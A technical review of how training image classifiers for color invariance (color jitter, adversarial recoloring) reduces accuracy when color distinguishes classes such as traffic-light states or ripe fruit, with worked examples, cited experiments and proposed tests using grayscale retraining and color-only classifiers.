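# The accuracy cost of color invariance when color carries class information

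## Color as class information and as unwanted variation

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "car" or "red light", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from many labeled pictures. Color is useful for predicting some labels but misleading for others, so engineers often train for color invariance, which means the model's output should stay the same when the picture's colors change. This protects against errors from odd lighting and badly adjusted cameras, but it reduces accuracy when color distinguishes two classes.

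Color can be class information for one object in a photograph and unwanted variation for another. Suppose a photograph shows a red car at a red traffic light, and an engineer shifts every color in it a third of the way around the color circle to help a car detector work with faulty cameras. The car and the light both turn green, so the label "car" is still correct but "red light" is now wrong.

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for testing traffic-light detectors that separates these cases. When the tool imitates a camera fault such as overexposure, the detector should report the same light as before. When the tool changes a lamp from red to green, it also changes the label and turns the lamp upside down, because the red bulb belongs at the top or on the left.

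Position is thus a second cue to a light's state, and a model loses less by ignoring color when more such cues are available. *Street Crossing Aid Using Light-weight CNNs for the Visually Impaired* (2019) describes a pedestrian-signal classifier that confused the red man with the yellow countdown, because both colors fell somewhere between red and yellow in poor images. Its developers added random color changes so that the network would rely more on the symbol's shape. Plain round lamps have fewer cues besides color. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of driving scenes, a simple rule distinguishes red from green lights using only hue, saturation and brightness, and confuses them in at most 1.34% of cases. Classes like these, which differ mainly or only in color, are color-defined classes.

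### Reflectance and illuminant

A camera records the light that reaches its lens, and that light depends both on the surface and on the lamp or sky above it. For a matte surface, van de Sande, Gevers and Snoek (2010), in *Evaluating Color Descriptors for Object and Scene Recognition*, write the value of a pixel at position $x$ as

$$f_k(x) = \int e(\lambda)\, s(x,\lambda)\, \rho_k(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

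Here $k$ is the red, green or blue channel, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, and $e$ is the illuminant, the light falling on the scene. The reflectance $s$ is the share of light the surface returns at each wavelength, and $\rho_k$ is the camera's sensitivity in channel $k$. The integral adds up the product over the visible spectrum.

Only the reflectance belongs to the object. But the pixel holds just three sums, and different scenes can produce the same three. A common simplification treats a change of light as a separate multiplication of each channel. Take a gray wall with red, green and blue values of 0.5 each, and a warm lamp that multiplies them by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. The result is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, a dull orange. An orange-brown wall in white light could give exactly the same numbers. (On finished photographs the multiplication is only approximate, because cameras process the colors further.)

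Reflectance can identify a class. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give the examples of fruit, whose color can show ripeness, and monkshood, whose purple-blue distinguishes it from a snapdragon. For a signal lamp, the color of the emitted light can identify the class instead. The illuminant usually carries no information about the class, but a label such as "sunset" describes the light itself.

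Nuisance variation is change in an image that does not alter the correct label. It includes most changes of illuminant and some differences in reflectance, such as those between cars painted different colors. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes roughly between man-made objects such as cars and chairs, for which a model can safely ignore surface color, and natural classes such as birds and food, for which it probably needs that information.

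The color of the illuminant can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Cameras try to remove the illuminant's tint with white balance, and a wrong correction leaves a color cast over the whole picture. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) simulated such errors on the validation pictures of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Six networks trained on unaltered pictures lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. The networks date from 2012 to 2015 and newer ones may well lose less, but the result explains why engineers want some color invariance.

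### Hue, saturation, brightness and perceived difference

Red, green and blue values are awkward for describing a color change, so most software converts them to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the position of a color on the color circle, from 0 to 360 degrees, with red at 0, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation is the strength of the color, from gray to vivid, and value is its brightness. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* that hue is circular, while saturation and brightness each have a minimum and a maximum. Rotating the hue back therefore undoes a hue shift, at least in theory. If a change pushes saturation past its maximum, however, software has to cut it off, and the original saturation is lost. Hue is also unstable near gray, where slight pixel noise can move it to the opposite side of the circle.

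Equal steps in HSV also do not look equally large. In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination adopted two color spaces, CIELAB and CIELUV, to address this. Each has one axis for lightness and two for color, and a given distance is meant to correspond to about the same perceived difference anywhere in the space. Neither fully achieves this, but both come closer than RGB or HSV.

The choice of color space affects which recolorings a limit on color change allows. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) searched for recolorings that make a classifier fail. When they limited the change in RGB, one of their example pictures had conspicuous bright green patches, while the CIELUV version looked more realistic. However, the perceived size of a color change does not determine whether the class changes. Two bird species may differ by a tint that a casual viewer would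 miss, while changing a car from red to blue leaves it in the same class.

### Color jitter and its units

Color jitter is the usual way to train for color invariance. Each time a training image is used, the software randomly changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue but keeps its label. In PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, a brightness setting of 0.4 multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, with every value equally likely. Contrast and saturation work the same way. For hue, a setting of *h*, which can be at most 0.5, shifts the hue by a random amount between −*h* and *h*.

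PyTorch's *adjust_hue*, which applies this kind of shift by a chosen amount, measures it in fractions of the full color circle, so 0.5 moves a color 180 degrees to its complement. A hue setting of 0.1 therefore means a shift of up to 36 degrees in either direction, enough to turn pure red into orange. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which tests nine models on hue-rotated ImageNet pictures, also writes hue as a number from 0 to 1.

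Other software uses different defaults and sometimes a different scale. Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO object detectors, also uses fractions of the hue circle, but its default is only 0.015. In the Albumentations library's *HueSaturationValue*, hue wraps around at 180 instead of 360 on ordinary 8-bit images, so each unit is two degrees. Anyone who reads its default limit of 20 as degrees therefore allows twice the change they intended. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) uses the same scale with a limit of 5, which is deliberately narrow because the vehicle's color is the label.

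| Software or study | Hue setting | Largest shift either way |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, example setting | 0.1 | 36° |
| PyTorch, maximum | 0.5 | 180° |
| Ultralytics, default | 0.015 | 5.4° |
| Albumentations, default | 20 | 40° |
| *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* | 5 | 10° |

Hue jitter imitates real color casts poorly. The warm lamp in the example above turns gray into orange but shifts the hue of a strong red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) by less than 3 degrees. A hue shift of 36 degrees leaves the gray unchanged and turns the red orange. Afifi and Brown similarly object that color augmentation in general produces colors that hardly ever occur, such as "green skin or purple grass", and does not resemble the casts that cameras produce. A model trained on a wide range of hues can therefore still be poorly prepared for a wrong white balance.

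### Training on the worst case

Jitter draws its color changes at random. Adversarial training uses the change that hurts the model most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form. Averaged over $n$ training images, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

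Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which training adjusts. Image $i$ is $x_i$, and its correct label is $y_i$. The change to that image is $\delta_i$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The goal is to find the parameters that minimize the average loss when each image has undergone the allowed change that maximizes its loss.

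In practice, a program alternates between the two problems. It searches for a harmful change to each image by taking small steps that raise the loss, moving back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step leaves it. It then updates the model on the altered images, as in ordinary training.

Adversarial color training replaces $x_i+\delta_i$ with a recolored image $t(x_i)$, where $t$ is one of the allowed recolorings. In the attack by Laidlaw and Feizi, a single function recolors every pixel, so pixels of the same color change in the same way. Jitter has the same form, except that it averages over random recolorings instead of taking the maximum. If a few of the allowed recolorings are damaging, jitter samples them occasionally, while a worst-case search tends to select them every time. Both kinds of training keep the label $y_i$ fixed, regardless of how the colors change.

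A threat model is the set of changes that a model has to withstand. The term comes from computer security, but in color work the changes can come from a badly set camera as well as from an attacker. A bound is the largest change that the threat model allows along one dimension, such as 36 degrees of hue. Laidlaw and Feizi set a separate bound for each of the three axes of the color space and add a penalty that keeps similar colors moving in similar directions.

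Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when each image has undergone the worst change within the bound. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy as long as "no change" is one of the options, and it can be much lower. The recoloring attack of Laidlaw and Feizi cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Measured robust accuracy also depends on how good the search for the worst change was, because a weak search misses failures and overestimates robust accuracy.

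Both scores compare the model's answer with the original label. This comparison is fair for robust accuracy only if the bound on color change is smaller than the label-changing distance, which is the smallest color change that turns an image into a correct example of another class.

### Invariance and equivariance

Withstanding a color change can mean two different things for what goes on inside a model. Lengyel and colleagues write invariance as

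$$\Phi(T_g x) = \Phi(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $T_g$ is a color change such as a hue shift by the angle $g$, and $\Phi$ is the model or one of its layers. The output is the same with and without the shift, so nothing downstream can recover which color the object had. Equivariance is a looser requirement:

$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\, \Phi(x)$$

Under equivariance, the output changes in a known way, which $T'_g$ describes. For example, if the hue rotates by 120 degrees, the same feature values may appear in different slots. Later layers can still use the color, and color equivariant networks have this property by design. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ is the identity.

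The tests by Lu and colleagues apply both formulas to traffic lights. Adding rain or overexposure to a picture should not change the detector's output. Switching a light from red to green should make the same switch in the output and change nothing else. A detector that satisfied the invariance formula for every hue shift could pass the second test only by using other cues, such as the position of the lit bulb, which changes because the tool also turns the traffic light upside down.

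### The older view of color invariants

Computer vision researchers knew about this trade-off before neural networks became dominant. They designed descriptors, numerical summaries of small image regions, by hand and often built them from color invariants, quantities that stay constant when the light changes. A simple invariant divides the red value by the sum of all three channels, $r = R/(R+G+B)$, and does the same for green. If the light doubles, all three channel values double and $r$ stays the same. But dark gray, light gray and white surfaces each have three equal channel values, so $r$ is one third for all of them. *Improving Perceptual Color Difference using Basic Color Terms* (2012) cites this kind of inability to tell black, gray and white apart as a reason to prefer methods that only partly normalize color.

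Van de Sande and colleagues measured the trade-off on 1,000 objects photographed under controlled lamps. In one test they varied the number and direction of white lamps, so the color of the light stayed the same. A descriptor with added invariance to light color did worse than simpler ones that canceled only brightness. They write that its extra invariance "comes at the price of reduced discriminative power", meaning it is less able to tell classes apart. On a benchmark of nearly 10,000 photographs in 20 categories, they found a similar loss for categories including birds, boats and horses. On frames from television news, however, the same descriptor did not differ significantly from the simpler ones. The loss of accuracy from invariance seems to depend on the classes and on how much the light varies in the data.

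The view has carried over to neural networks. Yang and colleagues hold that invariant networks discard information that is especially valuable for fine-grained classification, which means telling closely related classes apart. Zini and colleagues make the same criticism of color jitter in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels by learning to give two altered copies of a picture the same features. They also grant that strong jitter is useful there. If the colors of the two copies stay close, the network can match them by color alone, and it probably learns less about shape and texture.

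## Why a color bound that is too wide costs accuracy

A color bound is too wide when some of the recolorings it allows change the correct label. Training keeps the original label on those images, so the model learns wrong answers for them and may stop using color even on unaltered images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem for changes to pixel values. It does not study color, but most of its argument applies to it.

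### Errors on both sides of the label-changing distance

The argument starts with a labeling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, an idealized judge who gives the correct label for any image, or the answer $\bot$ ("none of these") when the image belongs to no class. In experiments a group of people plays this role. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the smallest change that produces a correct example of another class has the size

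$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is its size. For color, $\Delta$ becomes a recoloring, we might measure its size in degrees of hue, and $\varepsilon^*(x)$ becomes the label-changing distance.

Suppose a traffic lamp has a hue of 0 degrees. People call it red until its hue shifts 30 degrees toward yellow, when they start calling it amber, or 50 degrees toward pink. The label-changing distance is the smaller of these shifts, 30 degrees. With a bound of 20 degrees, a model can give the same correct answer under every allowed change and still be wrong about a lamp shifted 40 degrees toward pink, so it may be too sensitive. With a bound of 40 degrees, a model that gives the same answer under every allowed change must label a lamp "red" even when it has shifted 40 degrees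 toward yellow and is now amber. That is an invariance error, a failure to change the answer when the correct label has changed.

Any model that satisfies the wide bound must make the errors on amber lamps, whereas a model that satisfies only the narrow bound may well get the pinkish lamps right, even though the bound doesn't protect them.

A separate limit for each direction would help with this lamp, and a better measure of distance might help more generally. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance aligned with the oracle, meaning one that places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could keep one labeled example of each class and give each new image the label of the nearest example, which would always be correct. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier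 could set the distance to 0 for two images with the same label and to 1 otherwise.

Changing the color space therefore cannot fully solve the problem. But the lemma rules out only a perfect distance, and a rough one can still be useful if the bound is conservative.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. This condition is right but does not help much, because a training program cannot check it. Someone still has to choose a bound that keeps the true label the same.

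Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, that networks can be too invariant even without robustness training. They constructed images that looked like one photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities from an ImageNet network as a different photograph. They partly blame the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using more of the class information once it can already predict the labels.

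*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) then connected excessive invariance to robustness. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust but useless. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. Small pixel changes rarely affect it, but a "1" and a "4" that look quite different to a person can become identical. Grayscale conversion can do the same to colors. With the common weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 for red, green and blue, a pure red (255, 0, 0) and a dark green (0, 130, 0) both become gray level 76, and nothing later in the model can separate them.

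### Altered digits that people relabeled

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a benchmark of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks could withstand large pixel changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a training digit of another class, rotated, shifted or resized it slightly to align it with the test digit, and then changed the test digit's pixels to match it as closely as the bound allowed. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by at most 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the bound used. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

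| Alteration | Bound per pixel | Digits that people relabeled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The researchers then ran these digits through a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can make the answer wrong. The proof assumes that the original label stays correct after any such change. The proof was valid, but the bound included changes that turned one digit into another. On the 100 automated alterations at that bound, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time. Its agreement with the people's labels fell to 12% on the handmade digits.

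An undefended network also did poorly, though less so. Among the automated alterations at 0.4 that people had relabeled, it agreed with the new label in 51% of cases, while a defended model with 60% robust accuracy at the same bound agreed in 8%. A cautious bound may not solve the problem, because networks trained at 0.2 also did worse than the undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. The invariance seems to extend beyond the bound used in training.

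These percentages come from a deliberate search for label changes, so they do not estimate how often a random change would alter a digit's label. The digits also had no color, so the percentages cannot be used to determine how many degrees of hue are safe. With color too, though, a robustness score based on the old labels can differ from one based on the labels people would give.

There is similar evidence from photographs, again for pixel changes. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared four training methods on CIFAR-10 at bounds of 8 and 16 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. Clean accuracy was between 5 and 16 percentage points lower at the larger bound. For the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, it fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting labels, and show a frog that looks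 partly like a deer after the attack but is still labeled "frog" in training. This is plausible, but a larger bound also makes training harder in other ways, so conflicting labels may not explain the whole drop.

Addepalli and colleagues treated the smaller bound as safe because people could not see the changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt this in a small study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They showed people pictures from an attack at 8 steps on their most robust network, and they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of such pictures, which would put even human accuracy at about 90%.

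### Losses that a clean test set can miss

A model can ignore real class information without losing clean accuracy if the dataset contains a second cue that almost always agrees with the first. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which one feature determines the correct label and a second agrees with it in nearly all of the collected data. Robust training can favor the second feature if it is harder to disturb. The resulting model scores well on both clean and robust accuracy, but it fails completely when someone changes only the feature that determines the label.

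For traffic lights, the position of the lit bulb could be such a cue. A model that has learned only "top means red" can do well on a test set of upright, three-lamp signals but fail on a single round lamp that changes color, and this failure would not show up in its clean accuracy.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, measured a hidden loss of this sort on a task where they could prove which answers were correct. Given a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, their networks had to pick the links that connect all the points with the lowest total weight. Attaching extra material through one link never changes the answer for the original graph, but attaching it through two links can. Training the networks to ignore one-link attachments left accuracy on unaltered small graphs essentially unchanged.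 But when a two-link attachment did change the answer, the trained networks responded in only 66% to 79% of cases, down from 97.6%.

The task did not require this loss. When Dong and Qin instead ran the conventionally trained network separately on each tightly connected part of the graph, it ignored every harmless attachment they tested and still responded to the others. So some of the loss from invariance can come from the training method, even when all the allowed changes are harmless.

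### The half-gap condition

A bound can also cause conflicts before it reaches an image of another class. Protecting an image up to a bound $b$ means giving its correct label to everything within $b$ of it. Suppose two images with different correct labels are a distance $D$ apart. If $b$ is greater than $D/2$, the point halfway between them is within $b$ of both, and the model would have to give it two different labels. A single bound can therefore protect both images only up to $D/2$.

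Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use this fact to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a dataset under attack. They look for pairs of differently labeled examples no more than twice the bound apart, since a classifier can label at most one image of each pair correctly under every allowed change. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove the converse. If all differently labeled examples are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust up to $r$. An image that moves by at most $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so its label does not change (apart from possible ties at exactly $r$).

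Suppose two photographs of a tomato differ only in hue, with the ripe one at 20 degrees and the unripe one at 80. Because they are 60 degrees apart, their ranges overlap if the bound on hue shifts is more than 30 degrees. PyTorch's hue setting of 0.1 allows shifts of up to 36 degrees in either direction, so the ripe tomato can take any hue from −16 to 56 degrees and the unripe one any hue from 44 to 116. Between 44 and 56 degrees, training presents the same picture under both labels. Random jitter lands in this overlap one time in six, while a worst-case search can choose a hue there every time.

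Clean accuracy need not fall yet. A model could call every hue up to 56 degrees ripe, which would fully protect the ripe tomato and still label the unaltered unripe one correctly. Protecting one tomato means mislabeling the unaltered photo of the other only once the bound reaches the full 60 degrees. But real classes cover a range of hues, so this conflict usually arises between their closest members at a much smaller bound than between their typical members.

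The half-gap and the label-changing distance are separate limits. If people call a tomato ripe up to 65 degrees, the unripe one at 80 has a label-changing distance of only 15, so a bound of 30 is too wide for it. The half-gap can also be the stricter limit. Suppose a pedestrian signal is either red at 0 degrees or green at 120, and people would not call a yellow signal either one. A bound of 70 degrees might not turn either signal into a correct example of the other, but both could reach the same yellow.

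The half-gap measured from a dataset's examples can be larger than a change that alters an image's label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured it for pixel changes on four image benchmarks and found the classes well separated. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data, and they blame current training methods for the losses. On MNIST, the closest differently labeled training digits were 0.737 apart, which gives a half-gap of about 0.37, but in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, people relabeled 21% of the automated alterations at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the half-gap in the training set was 0.106, but some labels appeared to change at about 0.031.

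A dataset holds only some of the correct examples of each class. Two photographs also usually differ in background, pose and framing, which adds to the distance between them. The gap between collected examples can therefore show that a bound is too wide, but it cannot show that a bound is safe. For color, it would be better to compare objects of similar shape and measure only the difference in color.

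### A worked example with hue and shape

A small calculation shows how accuracy falls as the bound widens. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a model receives one number for hue and one for shape, both in abstract units rather than degrees. Hue averages +2 in the first class and −2 in the second, while shape averages +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Both numbers also contain independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, so hue is the better cue, but shape is useful too.

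A linear rule adds the two numbers, with a weight $w$ on hue and a weight of 1 on shape, and chooses the first class if the total is positive. For that class the total averages $2w+1$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^2+1}$. Someone who may shift hue by up to $b$ will shift it toward the other class, which lowers the average by $bw$. The second class is a mirror image, so for any $w$ of zero or more

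$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2w+1}{\sqrt{w^2+1}}\right), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(2-b)\,w+1}{\sqrt{w^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Setting the derivative of the second fraction to zero gives $w = 2-b$. The best robust rule thus reduces the weight on hue in step with the bound and reaches zero at $b=2$.

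At a bound of 1, for example, both weights are 1. Clean accuracy is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(2.12)$, or 98.3%, and robust accuracy is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(1.41)$, or 92.1%. The undefended rule, which is best for unaltered images, keeps $w=2$ at every bound.

| Bound | Weight on hue | Clean accuracy, robust rule | Robust accuracy, robust rule | Robust accuracy, undefended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
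| 0 | 2 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 96.3% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 67.3% |

Clean accuracy falls slowly at first as the bound widens, then steeply. It drops by less than half a percentage point between 0 and 1, but by more than 12 points between 1.5 and 2. At 2, which is half the gap between the hue averages, the rule ignores hue and uses only shape. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the worst shifts happen. If they always happen, the robust rule is right 84% of the time and the undefended rule 67%. If they never happen, the robust rule is almost 15 points less accurate than the undefended one.

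A more complicated rule would not do better here. An attacker can move every hue by $b$ toward the other class, which leaves two normal distributions with averages at $\pm(2-b)$ for hue and ±1 for shape. A linear rule is the best possible classifier for those distributions, and it keeps its accuracy against every other allowed shift. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the general result for normally distributed classes and note that an attacker can erase any feature whose average is smaller than the bound.

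In this example, robustness would not reduce accuracy if shifts could go equally far in every direction, affecting hue and shape alike, because the same rule would be best at every bound. Accuracy falls because a color bound singles out one feature. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, find that unequal class sizes create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy even when no feature is singled out, and that no amount of training data removes it. With three classes in a row along one feature, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one. Amber lies between red and green in hue, so the most robust classifier might never predict amber if hue were the only cue.

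### Why random shifts cost less

Color jitter shifts hue by a random amount instead of the worst-case amount, with every value between $-b$ and $b$ equally likely. This adds $b^2/3$ to the variance of hue and leaves its averages at +2 and −2. Fisher's linear rule weights each independent feature by its average divided by its variance. At $b=2$ the variance of hue is 7/3, so its weight is 0.86, compared with 1 for shape. Clean accuracy is then 98.0%, compared with 84.1% for worst-case training over the same range.

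A random shift is as likely to move an image away from the other class as toward it. This makes hue noisier, but in this example a shifted hue still separates the classes better than shape does. The worst shift always goes toward the other class, and at $b=2$ it can move both averages to zero, which leaves no information in hue. Training on random shifts also protects less than training on the worst shift. Fisher's rule has a robust accuracy of 77.6% at this bound, which is better than the undefended rule but worse than the robust one.

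The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Hue is circular. In the example, the random shifts can grow to 4 and still leave 94.0% clean accuracy. On the color circle, jitter of 180 degrees either way makes every hue equally likely, and random training then removes hue information completely.
- Networks are not linear. They can give color a large weight for lamps and a small one for cars, while the rule above uses the same weight for every image.
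- The class is fixed before the shift and never changes. The whole loss comes from giving up a useful cue. In real images, a wide bound can also attach wrong labels, as with the altered digits.

The exact percentages therefore do not transfer to photographs, but the shape of the curve and the gap between random and worst-case training are more likely to transfer.

### Colored digits

Lengyel and colleagues ran two experiments on versions of MNIST with colored digits. In the first, the network had to name both the digit and its color (red, green or blue), which made 30 classes. The training set had only 1,514 images, with many examples of some classes and few of others, and the test set had 250 images per class. They compared ordinary networks and color equivariant ones, which share what they learn about shape across colors, with a color-blind version of each.

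| Network | Accuracy on 30 classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, grayscale input | 24.2% |
| Equivariant, made invariant at the end | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, color input | 71.6% |
| Color equivariant | 91.4% |

A network that recognizes every digit but cannot distinguish the three colors can get at most a third of this test right. The two color-blind networks are not far below that limit, so most of their errors probably come from the missing color rather than poor digit recognition. When Lengyel and colleagues added color jitter, the networks that could use color did no better than the color-blind equivariant one. Random recoloring can therefore reduce accuracy as much as built-in invariance does when color defines the classes.

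The equivariant network outperformed the ordinary one for a different reason. Both could use color, but the equivariant network could apply what it had learned from a common red "4" to a rare blue "4". Its advantage was largest for the rarest classes.

In the second experiment, the network classified only the digit, and color was a hint. Each of the ten digits had a typical hue, 36 degrees from the next, and the hue of each example varied around it. Lengyel and colleagues increased this spread from zero until all hues were about equally likely. The equivariant network was more accurate than its invariant version when the spread was small, but less accurate at standard deviations of 48 degrees or more. Jitter lowered accuracy when the spread was small and raised it when the spread was large.

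Color still seems to be informative above a spread of 48 degrees, although Lengyel and colleagues explain the switch by saying that it is not. At 48 degrees, about 95% of a digit's examples are within 96 degrees of its typical hue. An image is therefore unlikely to show a digit whose typical hue is farther than that from the image's own hue, which rules out nearly half of the color circle as likely typical hues. A better explanation may be that, with only 1,000 training images, the remaining color information helped the network too little to justify the capacity needed to learn it. With more images or fewer classes, invariance might start to improve accuracy only at a larger spread, so the 48-degree threshold may not apply to other tasks.

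## Testing whether color carries class information in a dataset

In the colored-digit experiments, the researchers chose how much color revealed about the class, but anyone working with real photographs has to measure this before choosing a bound on color change. Four tests are useful, roughly in this order: retrain the network on grayscale copies, classify the images from their colors alone, shift the hue of the test images, and calculate how strongly individual neurons depend on color. Only retraining without color measures how much color adds to accuracy. The other three tests take less computation and help explain the result.

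### Retraining on grayscale copies

To test whether color carries class information, researchers can train the same network twice with the same settings, once on the color images and once on grayscale copies, then test each version on images in the format it was trained on. Neither run should include hue or saturation jitter, which could keep the color network from using color. The difference in accuracy shows how much color adds for this network beyond brightness, shape and texture.

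The accuracy difference between networks trained on color and grayscale images can be very small. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) compared the two using ResNets, a standard family of image networks, on six benchmarks. Training on grayscale changed average accuracy by at most about 1.1 percentage points, and the grayscale network was slightly more accurate on two benchmarks. Every difference was smaller than the spread between training runs of the color network.

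The result also depends on the size of the network. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) describes the same comparison for face recognition. A ResNet with 18 layers was significantly less accurate when trained on grayscale images, but one with 101 layers showed no significant difference on standard benchmarks. A test on a small stand-in network may therefore overestimate the value of color, so it is safer to test the network that will be used.

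Grayscale conversion can also leave some color information in the image, in which case the test underestimates what color adds. Pure green becomes a much lighter gray than pure blue, for example, so a network can sometimes infer the hue from the brightness. This seems to have happened in Lengyel and colleagues' (2023) second digit experiment. Their ordinary network with grayscale input reached 89.9% accuracy when each digit had exactly one hue, but 79.9% when all hues were about equally likely. If the conversion had removed all the color information, the hues should have made no difference.

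Grayscale conversion can also remove contrast that the network needs. A red flower and the green leaves behind it may have nearly the same gray level, which makes the flower's outline harder to find. Accuracy then falls even if every species in the dataset is red. An extra training run can help separate the loss of contrast from the loss of hue. In this run, the hue of each training and test image is shifted by a random angle from the whole color circle, which keeps most of the contrast between flower and leaves but hides the flower's original hue. If accuracy falls on grayscale but not in this run, the network probably needed the contrast rather than the hue.

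### Why the comparison has to be class by class

Average accuracy over a dataset can hide a large loss on a few classes defined by color. Suppose a dataset has 100 classes with 100 test images each. Color is irrelevant to 96 of them, and a color network labels 90% of their images correctly. The other four classes are ripe tomatoes, unripe tomatoes, red signal lamps and green signal lamps, and the color network labels 95% of those images correctly. A grayscale network can still tell a tomato from a lamp, but it has to guess the color, so it labels only half of those images correctly.

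| Classes | Color | Grayscale, other classes unchanged | Grayscale, other classes gain 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 other classes | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 4 color-defined classes | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of all 100 | 90.2% | 88.4% | 90.3% |

In the third column, the average falls by 1.8 points, which many teams would accept in exchange for robustness. In the last column, the network has learned shapes a little better without color, and the average rises. But in both cases the network has lost 45 points on the four classes and can no longer distinguish a red light from a green one. So a few classes could still need color even though Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette measured only small average differences.

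Accuracies for single classes are noisy. With 100 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 points. The CUB benchmark of 200 bird species has only about 29 test images per species, so at 60% accuracy the standard error is about 9 points. Among 100 classes, around five will differ by more than two standard errors by chance alone. Repeating both training runs with several random seeds helps show whether the same classes lose accuracy each time.

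The classes that the grayscale network confuses can also help show whether color carried class information. If the network mislabels unripe tomatoes mostly as ripe ones, color probably separated the two classes. If the new errors are scattered over many unrelated classes, poor contrast or ordinary noise is a more likely cause.

### Classifying from color alone

This test removes shape and keeps color. It reduces each image to either its average color, which is three numbers, or a color histogram, which records the share of pixels in each range of colors. A simple classifier then learns to predict the class from these numbers. If it is clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common class, color and class are related in the dataset.

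The classifier has to be trained on the color summaries. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested existing networks on CIFAR-10 pictures in which every pixel had the picture's average color. An ordinary network got 8.0% right, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. But it hadn't been trained on such pictures, so its score doesn't show that average color carries no class information. Networks adversarially trained on pixel changes got between 15.6% and 17.6%, so average color must carry some. A classifier trained on average colors might well do better.

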